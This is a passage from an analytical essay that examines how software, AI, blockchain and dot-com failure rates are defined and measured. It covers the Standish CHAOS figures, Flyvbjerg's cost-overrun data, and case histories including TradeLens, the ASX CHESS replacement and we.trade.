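In 1994, Standish reported an average cost overrun of 189%, which would bring the cost of a $1 million project to $2.89 million. Standish also wrote that projects would cost 189% of their estimates, which would make it $1.89 million. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), Jørgensen and Moløkken tried to find out which Standish had meant. They sampled 50 web pages that quoted the number and found that half used the larger meaning and half the smaller.

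Standish's own breakdown favours the smaller one. It puts 95.6% of the troubled projects in bands running up to a 400% overrun, and 4.4% above that. If the projects in each band sit at its middle, the lower bands contribute about 77 points to the average. For the average to reach 189, the top 4.4% would have to supply the other 112 points:

$$\frac{189 - 77}{0.044} \approx 2{,}550$$

The Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report gave an average cost overrun of 189%. For that figure to be right, the projects that ran over by more than 400% would need an average overrun of about 2,550%, or a final cost of more than 26 times the original budget. If they ran over by only a little more than 400%, the overall average would be about 95%. Jørgensen and Moløkken did a similar calculation and got close to 89%.

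Even an 89% overrun is much higher than other research has found. Three surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33% or 34%. Unlike Standish's average, those surveys included successful projects, but counting the successful 16% as exactly on budget only lowers Standish's figure to about 75%. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, reports that overruns usually average 30% to 40% and that 60% to 80% of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule.

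The most likely explanation is how Standish found its cases. In a later edition it described writing to and telephoning a random sample of senior IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories", which would tend to bring in more failures than successes. Robert Glass, a software engineer, recalled in a column for Communications of the ACM that writers in the 1980s had cited a US government study as proof of a "software crisis", until someone reread it and saw that it covered only projects already known to be failing. Glass did not claim that Standish's survey was equally biased, because nobody outside the firm knew how many answers came from that request. Standish told Jørgensen and Moløkken that explaining its methods would be like giving its business away.

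The trend in the figures is also suspicious. Standish's average overrun fell from 189% in 1994 to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. But cancellations rose from 31% to 40% between 1994 and 1996, and InfoQ reports that this worried Standish enough to hold back the 1996 survey while it investigated. Companies are unlikely to have halved their overruns in the two years after 1996. A sample that relied less and less on failure stories would explain the fall better, and may also explain some of the rise in success after 1994. The overruns for 2000 and 2002 agree with other surveys, so the later CHAOS figures are more trustworthy than the famous 1994 figure.

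*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) argues that Standish's old definition of project success partly measures how people estimate, because it compares results with estimates. Better sampling would not fix this. Suppose two managers each build the same system for $1.2 million. One estimated $1 million, so the project counts as an overrun. The other padded the estimate to $2 million and counts as a success, although that forecast was much further off. Rewarding managers on this measure would encourage them to pad. Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect how the projects had gone. Some organisations pad their estimates while others trim them to win approval, so an average across them has no clear meaning.

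### Most projects land near budget and a few cost many times more

In a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, both then at Oxford, compared budgets with final costs for 1,471 IT projects and found an average overrun of 27%. But one project in six ran over by 200% on average. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the rest must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

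Eleven years later Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, repeated the exercise with 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and companies supplied the rest. Among the 4,677 projects with usable cost data, the median project came in on budget, but the mean overrun was 80% of the estimated cost.

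The gap between these two numbers comes from a small group of disasters. In 495 projects, about 11% of the sample, the final cost was more than double the estimate. (The paper's own figure of 26.5% for this group seems to be a share of the projects that overran.) Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these cases follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. If $X$ is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, their fitted curve implies

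$$P(X > x \mid X > 2) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

Setting $x$ to 10 gives 0.12, so about one in eight of the projects that more than double their budgets cost over ten times their budgets. The actual share is higher, because projects above ten times lie above the fitted curve. On this curve, projects that more than double their budgets cost an average of $2 \times 1.3 / 0.3$, or about 8.7, times their budgets. These projects are 11% of the total and account for roughly half of the overall mean of 1.8 times budget. The other 89% average 0.99, almost on budget.

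Means in this sample can depend heavily on a single project. The most expensive one cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the sample's total spending, and removing it would cut the average cost of a private-sector project from $12.5 million to $5.0 million. A small workflow change budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000, which alone raises the mean ratio of actual to budgeted cost by 0.06.

Ordinary experience gives managers little warning of large cost overruns. If each project has an 11% chance of more than doubling its budget, and the projects are independent, a company has a 57% chance of running five without such an overrun. It may then conclude that its estimates are sound. Over ten projects, the chance of at least one such overrun rises to about two in three.

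Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme overruns occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. A fault in an isolated component affects only that component. When components exchange data, fixing one can break others, which then need fixing too. The team's computer simulation of such chain reactions produced the same kind of distribution. This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it caused these overruns. If it did, the failure of an AI pilot that runs separately from the company's other systems would cost little, and the risk of a huge bill would begin when the company connects the pilot to them.

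The sample probably makes IT projects look more successful than they are. It leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data, presumably those that keep good records. But an overrun is often not a failure, because the company may have paid more for something better. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix in a book on project costs, points out that when a project has a large overrun, its managers have almost always changed the design since the company first priced it.

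These records also cast doubt on Utley's statement that three quarters of ERP deployments fail. The 1,612 ERP projects in the sample had a median cost ratio of 0.9 and a mean of 1.3, the lowest of any project type, though some may have disappointed their users in ways a budget record would not show. Overruns stayed about the same size throughout the 13 years, whereas those Standish reported fell by three quarters in eight.

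### The 70% and the 90%

When RAND published its figure, the blog IP Carrier (2024) argued that it was nothing unusual, because 70% of organisational change programmes also fail. Managers have repeated this rule of thumb for three decades. Mark Hughes, a lecturer in change management, examined five published versions of it in 2011 and found no valid evidence for any of them. It goes back to 1993, when Michael Hammer and James Champy wrote in *Reengineering the Corporation* that 50% to 70% of companies redesigning their business processes did not get the dramatic results they wanted. They called this an "unscientific estimate", and it concerned only one management method. Hammer later complained that people had turned it into a law. By then people were counting companies that did not get dramatic results as failures, much as they turned Gartner's "erroneous outcomes" into failed AI projects.

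The claim that 80% to 95% of new products fail has a similar weakness, but in this case researchers have data to replace it. George Castellion and Stephen Markham reviewed the evidence in 2013 and put the rate near 40%. They argued that the higher figure persists because people keep repeating it and because it serves the interests of those who sell ways to avoid failure.

The stage at which counting begins accounts for much of the distance between 40% and 90%. In 1997 Greg Stevens and James Burley estimated how many industrial product ideas survive each stage of development:

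| Stage | Number surviving | Failure rate from here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ideas | 3,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small projects | 125 | 99% |
| Significant developments | 9 | 89% |
| Major developments | 4 | 75% |
| Launches | 1.7 | 41% |
| Commercial successes | 1 | |

A company with this record could truthfully report a failure rate of 41%, 89% or 99%. Pilots that never reach production belong in the middle rows, so they shouldn't be compared with a 40% failure rate for launched products. Cooper's *Why AI Projects Fail* finds that AI projects fail for much the same reasons as new products, mostly poor business practice, though the two could still fail at quite different rates. It also notes that there is little solid research on AI failures.

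### Data warehouses and customer-management software

Data warehouses, which collect a company's records in one place for analysis, and business intelligence tools, which turn those records into reports, are now standard despite terrible early reputations. Intel Capital's *B(I)ack to the (AI) Future*, an article from the chip maker's investment arm, compares AI agents with this earlier wave and quotes Gartner failure rates of 60% and of 70% to 80%, but it takes them from a trade website, not the original source. In a February 2005 press release, which is closer to an original source, Gartner predicted that through 2007 more than half of data warehouse projects would have "limited acceptance" or fail. Like the 85% for AI, this was a forecast, and it counted warehouses that few people used together with those that never worked.

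Analysts' published failure rates for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which records a company's dealings with its customers, also varied widely. The technology columnist Michael Krigsman collected them in 2009. Gartner reported 50% in 2001, the consultancy Butler Group 70% in 2002, AMR Research 18% in 2005 and 31% in 2006, and Forrester 47% in 2009. The true rate is unlikely to have fallen by about three quarters in three years and then risen again, so the analysts were probably counting different things, such as disappointed managers in one case and abandoned systems in another.

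Data warehouses and CRM both succeeded despite reported early failure rates of around half or more, which makes it more plausible that useful technologies normally start with many failed projects. But this evidence covers only two or three technologies, and their reported failure rates are as unreliable as the AI figures. It also cannot show that AI will succeed, since technologies that were abandoned may have had equally high early failure rates.

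### Do AI projects fail twice as often?

RAND puts the failure rate of AI projects at more than 80%, twice that of "corporate information technology (IT) projects that do not involve AI", in a sentence that *AI Apocalypse* quotes in full. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* widened the comparison group to "other technology projects". RAND's figures imply that a little over 40% of ordinary corporate IT projects fail, but RAND did not measure that rate. Bojinov's similar comparison was with corporate IT around 2013.

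Standish's data for 2011 to 2015 cover the right years, and they allow a check on how much the answer depends on the definition:

| What counts as a failed IT project | IT failure rate | An AI rate of 80% is |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancels the system or never uses it | 19% | 4.2 times as high |
| The result is not valuable, misses its goal or does not satisfy (each test taken alone) | 38% to 44% | 1.8 to 2.1 times as high |
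| The project is late, over budget or unsatisfactory | 71% | 1.1 times as high |

The claim that AI projects fail twice as often as IT projects can be supported if failure means a result that is not valuable. However, neither RAND nor Bojinov states the definition behind either number, and nobody has shown that the 80% uses this one. Using the bottom row of the table leads just as easily to Goedecke's conclusion that AI and IT projects do about equally well.

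Standish also counted only projects that already had approval, a budget, a schedule and a list of features, whereas many AI counts begin with pilots, which companies run to help them decide whether to build. S&P Global's finding that companies scrap 46% of AI proofs of concept has no counterpart in the CHAOS data, because companies rarely keep records of the prototypes they tried before approving an ordinary system. Perhaps the nearest match to Standish's 19% is a Gartner forecast, quoted by Intel Capital, that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. That is about double, but it is a forecast for one kind of AI, while Standish surveyed all kinds of software.

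The samples also differ. The AI rates that Kahn reported came from surveys of business leaders, while Standish's come from its own database of cases.

AI projects probably end early more often than other IT projects. A company that pilots a contract-reading tool is partly finding out whether the tool can read its contracts, whereas payroll software is already known to work. Cheap pilots raise the rate further. The size of the gap is unknown, but it is likely to be much smaller for AI tools that companies buy ready-made than for systems they build themselves, as with ordinary software.

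### Base rates by definition of failure

Published failure rates for IT projects without AI range from 11% to 95%, depending on how failure is defined, and from 11% to 80% if the least well-supported figures are excluded. Standish's 19% is the closest comparison for a company that has approved an AI system and wants to know whether it will reach regular use, though its risk of failure is probably higher. No ordinary IT figure fits a company that is only starting a pilot.

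| What counts as failure | Rate | Source | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost is more than double the budget | 11% | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Yes, as a minimum, since it omits cancelled projects |
| Company cancels the system or never uses it | 19% | Standish Group, 2015 | Roughly, because the method is undisclosed |
| Result is not valuable, off goal or unsatisfactory | 38% to 44% | Standish Group, 2015 | Roughly, for the same reason |
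| A launched product fails | About 40% | Castellion and Markham | Yes, but only for launched products |
| Project takes more effort or time than planned | 60% to 80% | Moløkken and Jørgensen | Yes, for planning but not for value |
| Project is late, over budget or unsatisfactory | 71% | Standish Group, 2015 | Only with the definition attached |
| CRM project fails | 18% to 70% | Analysts, 2001 to 2009 | No, the definitions vary |
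| Business intelligence project fails | 60% to 80% | Gartner, second-hand | No |
| Change programme fails | 70% | Hammer and Champy's guess | No |
| Project is late, over budget, incomplete or cancelled | 84% | Standish Group, 1994 | No, the sample probably favoured failures |
| New product fails | 80% to 95% | Popular claim | No |

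## What happened to enterprise blockchain projects

The failure rates quoted for blockchain range from about 80% to 92%, and they depend on definitions as much as the rates for ordinary IT do. Hardly any rest on published data about company projects. The histories of particular networks are better evidence because they show why companies gave up and whether AI pilots are likely to fail for the same reason.

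### How a shared ledger works

An enterprise blockchain gives companies that trade with one another a single record to share, so that they no longer have to reconcile separate ones. An example is we.trade, a network that a group of European banks opened in 2018 for small firms doing business across borders. The *2nd Global Enterprise Blockchain Benchmarking Study* (Rauchs, Blandin and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Cambridge, describes how a purchase went through it:

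1. Each bank checked its own business customers and gave the approved ones access.
2. A buyer placed an order through its bank, and the software entered the order in the ledgers of both the buyer's and the seller's banks.
3. The seller confirmed the order, and the seller's bank added the confirmation.
4. Tracking data could go onto the ledger as the goods moved.
5. When the deal met the agreed conditions, a smart contract (a program that runs on the ledger) sent out the payment notification.

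In a full blockchain, several members' computers also have to agree on the order of the entries. The order matters when entries conflict, as when a firm pledges the same invoice to two lenders and only the earlier pledge can count. Once the computers agree, they add the entries as a new block, and any member that keeps a full copy can check the whole chain. Members of an enterprise network know each other's identities, so they can also use ordinary contracts to punish cheating.

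A blockchain does not check whether an entry is true. If a clerk types in the wrong weight for a container, every copy of the ledger will show the wrong weight.

The ledger saves much work only if the other parties to a deal use it too. Suppose that moving a container involves five parties: the owner of the goods, a freight forwarder who arranges the transport, a shipping line, a port and a customs office. If a share $p$ of each kind has joined, independently of one another, then a firm that joins can handle a fraction

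$$p^{4}$$

of its shipments entirely on the ledger. When 60% have joined, that is 13% of shipments, and when 90% have joined it is 66%. The firm has to keep its old paperwork going for the rest, so it pays for two systems. Partly covered shipments are worth something, since a port can use early notice of a cargo even if the customs office has not joined. But the big savings come from dropping the paperwork.

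Rival shipping lines also have to join. A large exporter uses several lines, so a ledger that covers only one offers little more than that line's own website could.

### The 92% and other counts

In 2017 Deloitte's *Evolution of blockchain technology* used a keyword search to count 86,034 blockchain projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Only 8% were active, meaning that someone had updated them in the previous six months. The share was 15% for organisations' projects and 7% for individuals' projects.

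Deloitte also noted that about 90% of all GitHub projects go idle, so blockchain projects were about as likely to be abandoned as other software there. The median blockchain project had one contributor, and many were copies of someone else's code, so most cannot have been serious attempts to build anything for a company. Nearly 25,000 of the blockchain projects had started in the first half of 2017, and the 8% still active came to about 6,900. Even if every active project had started in that half-year, more than 70% of the projects started then would already have been idle by October.

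Journalists reported the 8% as a single-year failure rate of 92%. The headline of TNW's *26,000 blockchain projects launched in 2016, 92 percent are now dead* (2017) combined the number of projects started in 2016 with the share of all projects since 2009 that were idle. The Express Tribune wrote that 92% of the projects had failed over the course of the year. In February 2018, the finance blogger Skinner (2018) summarised the same data in *9 out of 10 blockchain trials go nowhere*, calling the projects trials. Skinner also wrote that companies, research institutions and start-ups had begun 9,000 projects in 2016, but Deloitte's figure of about 9,400 covers every year since 2009. These articles give the impression that thousands of companies cancelled pilots, but most of the idle projects Deloitte counted were code that programmers had lost interest in.

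Other figures do concern company projects:

| Figure | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 92% idle | GitHub projects, 2009 to 2017 | A keyword search of public code |
| 80% to 90% never get past a pilot | Enterprise projects, to 2020 | Constellation Research gives no method in its public summary |
| Under 12% maintained over two years | Proofs of concept | Gartner research |
| 80% to stay at the pilot stage through 2022 | Supply-chain projects | A Gartner forecast |

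The second row comes from Wilson (2020), *Taking Blockchain from Proof of Concept to Production*, a report by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Its summary mentions no survey or sample, and the full report costs $2,300, so most people who repeat the number have probably never seen the evidence for it. The third comes from CIO Africa's *Early blockchain success will be limited*, in which the Gartner analysts add that a proof of concept may be useful even if it goes no further, because it can teach a company that existing technology would do the job better. The last, from Gartner (2020), is a prediction that people could easily mistake for a finding, like the firm's 85% figure for AI.

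Even if Wilson's figure is right, it may not mean that the other projects had failed by 2020. Rauchs and colleagues found that the median live network had taken 25 months to get from its first proof of concept to production. If companies started twice as many pilots each year as the year before, and half of all pilots eventually succeeded, the formula used earlier for AI pilots gives a share in production of

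$$0.5 \times 2^{-25/12} \approx 12\%$$

which is inside Wilson's range. So in 2020 an optimist could have argued that the successes were still on their way. That argument looks worse in light of 451 Research's *Enterprise blockchain adoption is stalling* (2020), which found that production use among the companies it surveyed had not changed in two years. If half of the earlier pilots had merely been slow, they should have been arriving by then. Only 8% of the respondents thought blockchain had great potential to change their organisation within three years.

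A true conversion rate between 10% and 20% is therefore plausible, though nobody has published data to confirm it. Gartner's surveys found that about half of AI projects reached production, taking around eight months. If both sets of figures are roughly right, blockchain pilots took three times as long as AI pilots and succeeded less than half as often.

Completed projects also disappointed the people who paid for them. The World Economic Forum's *Is blockchain overhyped?* (2019) cites a survey in which companies expected a 24% return on their early blockchain projects and got 10%. In the same survey, 42% expected a noticeable improvement in their brand from merely announcing a project.

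### What the working networks were

Rauchs and colleagues studied 67 enterprise networks in 25 countries that were in production in 2019, and estimated that hundreds existed worldwide. Their sample shows what successful networks looked like, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it includes only networks that reached production.

Only two of the networks (3%) met the researchers' definition of a blockchain. In these two, several independent organisations had to agree on the entries without a central coordinator. Another 20% had a committed plan to get there. The remaining 77%, which Rauchs and colleagues called examples of the "blockchain meme", had little in common with such a system beyond some shared components and the name.

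Control of the networks was centralised, as was the technology. In 71% of them, a single organisation had started the network, and in 81% one organisation dominated governance. In most, a single outside provider ran all the network's computers in one cloud, and members connected to it much as they would to any online service. Of the networks shared between separate organisations, 57% linked business partners, such as a manufacturer and its suppliers, and 19% linked direct competitors.

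The networks in the 77% were running, so the figure is not another failure rate. Rauchs and colleagues thought these networks might eventually matter more than the real blockchains. Companies that would otherwise never have met to agree on common data formats did so because the project was called blockchain. The label was useful in that respect, but many companies were using an ordinary shared database and crediting blockchain for its benefits. Most live networks were not yet heavily used.

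The Cambridge team also surveyed organisations that had dropped a project. The most common reason, which 62% gave, was that they could see no tangible benefit. Confidentiality concerns were cited by 38%, a quarter said the technology did not suit the task, and 19% cited technical problems. Even so, two thirds of the organisations running blockchain projects said they were satisfied with them. Rauchs and colleagues suggest that people were counting the lessons they had learned as a benefit, though those who had championed the projects also had a reason to report satisfaction.

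### TradeLens: rivals joined, but customers would not pay

Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens in January 2018. It was meant to give everyone involved in moving a container the same up-to-date record of its location and documents. Maersk was then the world's largest container line, so it could start a network without assembling a consortium first.

Its size also put off the other shipping lines. Ten months after the announcement, only one other line, Pacific International Lines, had signed up, according to CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain*. Marvin Erdly, who ran the project at IBM, told CoinDesk, "Without that network, we don't have a product." The heads of two rivals, CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, had publicly dismissed the platform as unusable. Lars Jensen, a shipping consultant, recalled that the other lines asked who would own the intellectual property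 and learned that Maersk and IBM would.

The shipping lines had solved the problem of sharing a system with competitors almost 20 years earlier, when they set up the booking service INTTRA as a neutral company that they owned jointly and equally. It did not run on a blockchain, and 60 lines were using it by 2018. Competitors will share a system if they trust how it is owned and run. Blockchain was sold as removing the need for that trust, but the shared ledger did not settle who owned the software or who could change the rules.

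TradeLens then changed its governance, and rival carriers joined. Zim joined in April 2019, MSC and CMA CGM in May, and Ocean Network Express and Hapag-Lloyd by the end of July, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. By 2022 the platform had over 300 members and carried information on more than 65% of the world's container trade (GTR's *Maersk and IBM pull the plug on TradeLens*). *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption*, a case study from September 2022, proposed using its findings on TradeLens to explore how firms in other industries build successful platforms.

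On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that it would take TradeLens offline by the end of March 2023. The company said that the software worked, but that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved" and the business was not commercially viable. The statement did not include the project's cost.

TradeLens covered two thirds of the trade, yet closed for lack of collaboration. One explanation, given in *The closure of TradeLens* in the port of Barcelona's magazine, PierNext, is that shipping lines, ports and terminals had joined but most cargo owners and freight forwarders had not. Andrés Garrido, who runs a blockchain logistics start-up, said forwarders suspected Maersk of wanting to cut them out. Javier Gallardo, who runs Barcelona's port data system, said customers wanted to track their goods but would not pay what TradeLens charged. He thought more traditional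 technology might have done the same job for less.

*Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (Najati, 2025) compares TradeLens with shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, using the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage them. Ostrom found that such communities last when users help write the rules. Najati blames TradeLens's failure on a lack of engagement among participants, unclear governance and worries about confidentiality.

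Maersk blamed the failure of TradeLens on other companies' reluctance to collaborate, which may be a little kind to Maersk. A service worth more than it cost would probably have found customers even if they distrusted its owner. But both explanations depend on other companies joining. TradeLens was expensive partly because it tried to connect the whole industry, and it was worth little to an exporter until it had done so.

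### The Australian exchange: a failure without rivals

In December 2017 the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) decided to replace CHESS, the system that settles the country's share trades, with one based on a distributed ledger. After repeated delays, ASX asked the consultancy Accenture to review the project, and ASX stopped work on it in November 2022.

ASX's *CHESS Replacement* (2022) reports a charge of A$245 million to A$255 million before tax, because the exchange could no longer count the software as an asset. Trading firms had spent roughly another A$100 million preparing their own systems, according to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*. The combined cost was about A$350 million, and the system never settled a trade.

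Accenture found serious problems with the design and doubted that it could meet ASX's requirements. It made 45 recommendations, according to a later review by EY. FST Media reports that the teams had worked and reported separately, so they held different views of how far along the project was. Earlier in 2022, ASX had given investors an upbeat report on the project. It later admitted that the report was misleading and agreed to an A$20.5 million penalty (RTTNews' *ASX Admits Misleading Conduct On CHESS Project, To Pay A$20.5 Mln Penalty*). The Federal Court penalised the exchange in July 2026, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026).

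Other consequences were still appearing four years after the project stopped. Reuters' *ASX shareholder plans to seek court approval to sue former directors* (2026) reported in August that an investor planned to seek court permission to sue certain former ASX directors and officers on the company's behalf over the abandoned project. In October, The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages* (2026) described three years of outages and settlement delays after the failed overhaul. The regulator had ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital.

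ASX ran the settlement system, and brokers who wanted to trade Australian shares had to follow its plans, so joint adoption was not the problem. The project looks much more like the large custom systems in the Standish surveys, of which 6% succeeded. Blockchain may have made it harder, but the siloed teams and unclear progress that Accenture found could also occur in a payroll project. A shared ledger was also an odd choice. Wilson argues that the technology suits parties at arm's length who have to agree on a record in real time, whereas the Australian market already had a central operator that everyone relied on. In November 2023 ASX chose a conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services instead.

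### we.trade, Marco Polo and the crowded field of trade finance

Trade finance covers the loans and guarantees that let a seller ship goods before the buyer pays. It seemed ideal for blockchain because each deal involves several banks and firms in different countries that do not know one another and still exchange many paper documents.

In 2016, seven banks began the project that became we.trade, and the first real transactions went through in July 2018. Unlike TradeLens, it had no dominant owner. Rivals joined early, including three banks from a competing group, and by the end of 2018 it had 13 members. Its main product was a promise by the buyer's bank to pay once the deal met the agreed conditions.

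The network closed in mid-2022 after failing to raise more money. GTR gives the month as June, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) gives it as May. Twelve European banks owned the network, so the organisations that knew it best were not prepared to keep it going. A firm could use it only if its own bank and its trading partner's bank were both members. If a third of the firms in a country banked with members, a firm whose bank was a member could use the network with only a third of its possible partners there, and with none in countries that had no member bank.

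Marco Polo, a network that the software firm TradeIX built with a larger group of banks, was selling a similar payment commitment. In November 2022 GTR reported that the network was said to have shelved the commitment, and TradeIX became insolvent early the following year. Contour, a third network, concentrated on letters of credit, the traditional bank guarantee in foreign trade. It bought we.trade's rulebook in September 2022 and shut down in late 2023.

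The networks were competing for members they all needed. HSBC, one of the banks behind we.trade, also owned Serai, an online trade platform for small firms that it closed in 2022. GTR observed that shareholders often had stakes in several such ventures and were cutting back. For a bank, holding several small stakes was a cheap way to avoid missing out. But if every bank does this, members are spread over several networks, and none gets big enough to replace the paperwork.

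### What survived

Finance accounted for 43% of the live networks that Rauchs and colleagues studied, and the most successful survivors are also in finance. Most have one organisation in charge.

JPMorgan's ledger business, now called Kinexys, was moving about $2 billion a day in late 2024, or one dollar in 5,000 of the roughly $10 trillion that the bank's payments business handles daily. Broadridge, which processes trades for banks and brokers, has done better with a ledger for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. By late 2025 it was handling more than $300 billion of them a day. This is the closest enterprise blockchain has come to a clear success. The ledger serves a small number of large institutions that already dealt with one another constantly and relied on Broadridge.

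Tokenised assets are claims, such as shares in a fund, that the owner holds and transfers as entries on a blockchain. The investment firm BlackRock opened a tokenised fund in 2024 that grew past $1 billion within a year. In late 2025, tokenised funds holding US government debt were still worth less than $10 billion in total, while ordinary American money-market funds held over $7 trillion.

Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep each one worth a dollar or another fixed amount. More than $300 billion of them were in circulation in late 2025. The United States passed a law to regulate their issuers that July. People use them mostly to trade cryptocurrency, though businesses increasingly use them for payments abroad.

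In 2017, salespeople were offering a private ledger that would let competing companies do without a middleman. JPMorgan and Broadridge, however, are middlemen, as are Tether and Circle, which issue most stablecoins and hold the money behind them. Tether's and Circle's tokens also move on public blockchains that anyone can use. A manufacturer that paid for a supply-chain pilot in 2018 got nothing from the rise of stablecoins, even though both are called blockchain.

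The Global Shipping Business Network in Hong Kong may be the surviving project closest to the original promise of enterprise blockchain. CoinGeek's *China, Hong Kong take the lead in blockchain logistics* reports that its eight members, including the shipping lines Hapag-Lloyd and Cosco, have equal votes, which is roughly what the shipping lines had wanted from TradeLens. One network is weak evidence that equal votes were what the failed projects needed, particularly since Garrido says the Chinese government promotes this one.

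### Whether AI pilots fail in the same way

A person who uses ChatGPT to draft a contract benefits that afternoon, whatever other companies do, but in the container example the value of joining depended on four other parties. This explains why Challapally and colleagues found general-purpose chatbots in regular use at 40% of organisations within three years of ChatGPT's release, while TradeLens took more than a year to sign up the large shipping lines. It also explains how AI can spread after mostly failed pilots. If one team in ten finds a use for a tool, that team saves time and others can copy it, whereas a blockchain network that one firm in ten has joined saves its members almost nothing, so they leave.

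The difference is much smaller for AI tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task, which is where the 95% figure comes from. Such a tool has to connect to the company's databases, with the agreement of the people who run them. Legal and security staff have to approve it, and its users have to change how they work. Companies give similar reasons for abandoning these tools to the ones they gave for blockchain. RAND's interviewees complained of vague goals and of teams more interested in new technology than in the problem. Wilson attributes most blockchain failures to a mismatch between what the technology does and what the company expected. The organisations that Rauchs and colleagues surveyed named reluctance to change established processes as the main obstacle to wider adoption.

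The two waves differ in who can remove the obstacle, though a sceptic could fairly say that they look the same from the survey answers alone. A chief executive can order the sales department to share its data with the team building an AI tool, but Maersk could not order freight forwarders to use TradeLens. When an AI project stalls over access to data, the company can fix the problem internally if it thinks the result is worth the trouble. Many won't, which may be why so many pilots stop at that point.

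ASX could make everyone adopt its system, but it still lost about A$250 million because it was rebuilding the core of its business on a design that did not work. A bank that rebuilt its payments system around AI could fail in the same way, and the failure would affect its customers.

The need for joint adoption could also return as AI agents begin to deal with other companies' agents. A purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers is useful only if the suppliers' systems can connect to it, and Challapally and colleagues recommend frameworks for connecting agents. Google and Anthropic have transferred their main protocols for this to the Linux Foundation, a neutral non-profit, so that no competitor owns them. The same foundation hosted Hyperledger Fabric, the open-source code on which IBM built TradeLens, but other shipping lines still objected that Maersk owned part of TradeLens.

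## Survival rates of start-ups

About half of dot-coms failed, according to company records, but many people who expect AI to follow the dot-coms believe that almost all of them did. In the strategy+business article *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, the researchers Tim Laseter and David Kirsch write that most people they asked informally put the failure rate at around 90%. A survival rate means little without a date and a definition of which companies it covers, and most claims about AI start-ups include neither.

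### From exit rates to survival rates

An exit rate is the share of firms alive at the start of a year that stop operating during it. A survival rate is the share of a starting group still operating after a stated number of years. If 14% of firms exit every year, 86% are left after one year and 86% of those after two. After five years the share left is

$$0.86^5 \approx 0.47$$

Real exit rates change as firms age, and many firms are too young to have a five-year record. A firm that opened in 2001 and was still running in 2004 might or might not have reached its fifth birthday. Counting it as a survivor would flatter the result, and leaving it out would waste three years of evidence. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers also use for patients, gets round this by letting each firm count only for the years in which somebody observed it. If $r_t$ firms are under observation in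 their $t$-th year and $d_t$ of them exit, the estimated share surviving $T$ years is

$$S_T = \left(1-\frac{d_1}{r_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_2}{r_2}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{d_T}{r_T}\right)$$

Goldfarb and colleagues published the numbers needed to do this for their dot-coms:

| Year of life | Firms observed | Exits | Exit rate | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 681 | 20 | 3% | 97% |
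| 2 | 713 | 88 | 12% | 85% |
| 3 | 673 | 83 | 12% | 75% |
| 4 | 586 | 90 | 15% | 63% |
| 5 | 449 | 73 | 16% | 53% |

Fifty-three percent of the dot-coms lasted five years. A constant yearly exit rate of 14%, the average from 2000 to 2004, gives a lower figure of 47%, mainly because far fewer firms closed in the first year than that rate implies. The number of firms observed rises in the second year because 72 were already a year old when the record began.

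The usual survival figure for dot-coms, 48%, is the share of firms still operating in 2004, when some had been open for three years and others for eight or more. Laseter and Kirsch call it the five-year survival rate, as does the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006). The two rates happen to be close for dot-coms, but they would differ widely for a group of mostly new firms, as AI start-ups probably are.

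### The dot-coms that nobody remembers

Goldfarb and colleagues started from 1,142 funding requests that one venture fund in the north-eastern United States received around the peak of the dot-com boom. Most lists of dot-com failures come from news coverage, so they lean towards companies that raised and lost large sums. The fund's requests also include companies that received no coverage. They leave out founders who never sought venture money, but the sample resembled other venture-backed technology firms in most ways the researchers could measure, and may have been slightly weaker.

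Of the 1,142 proposals, 1,003 were for businesses that would earn their money on the internet. A firm counted as launched only if it had built a website and had something for sale. By that test, 205 of the 1,003 never launched, and another ten had incomplete records. Of the remaining 788 firms, 376 (48%) were still operating in 2004.

The researchers took most of the closing dates from old copies of websites in the Internet Archive. They counted a firm as closed if its site was still online but had not changed for years. For 63 firms that had blocked the archive, they assumed closure and picked the year at random, which makes the yearly exit rates slightly smoother than the true rates.

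They also counted a firm as a survivor if another company had bought it and still offered the service. There were 57 of these. Some may have been triumphs and others rescues, and the researchers couldn't tell which, because every announcement put a positive spin on the sale. The answer depends a good deal on these choices:

| Firms counted | Acquired firms as survivors | Acquired firms as exits |
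|---|---|---|
| 788 that launched | 48% | 40% |
| 993, adding the 205 that never launched | 38% | 32% |

All of these survival rates are correct for the same set of businesses. The bottom row is the relevant one for a person with a business plan and no product, and the top row for a customer choosing among suppliers that already have a product. The 95% figure for AI pilots also depended on its denominator.

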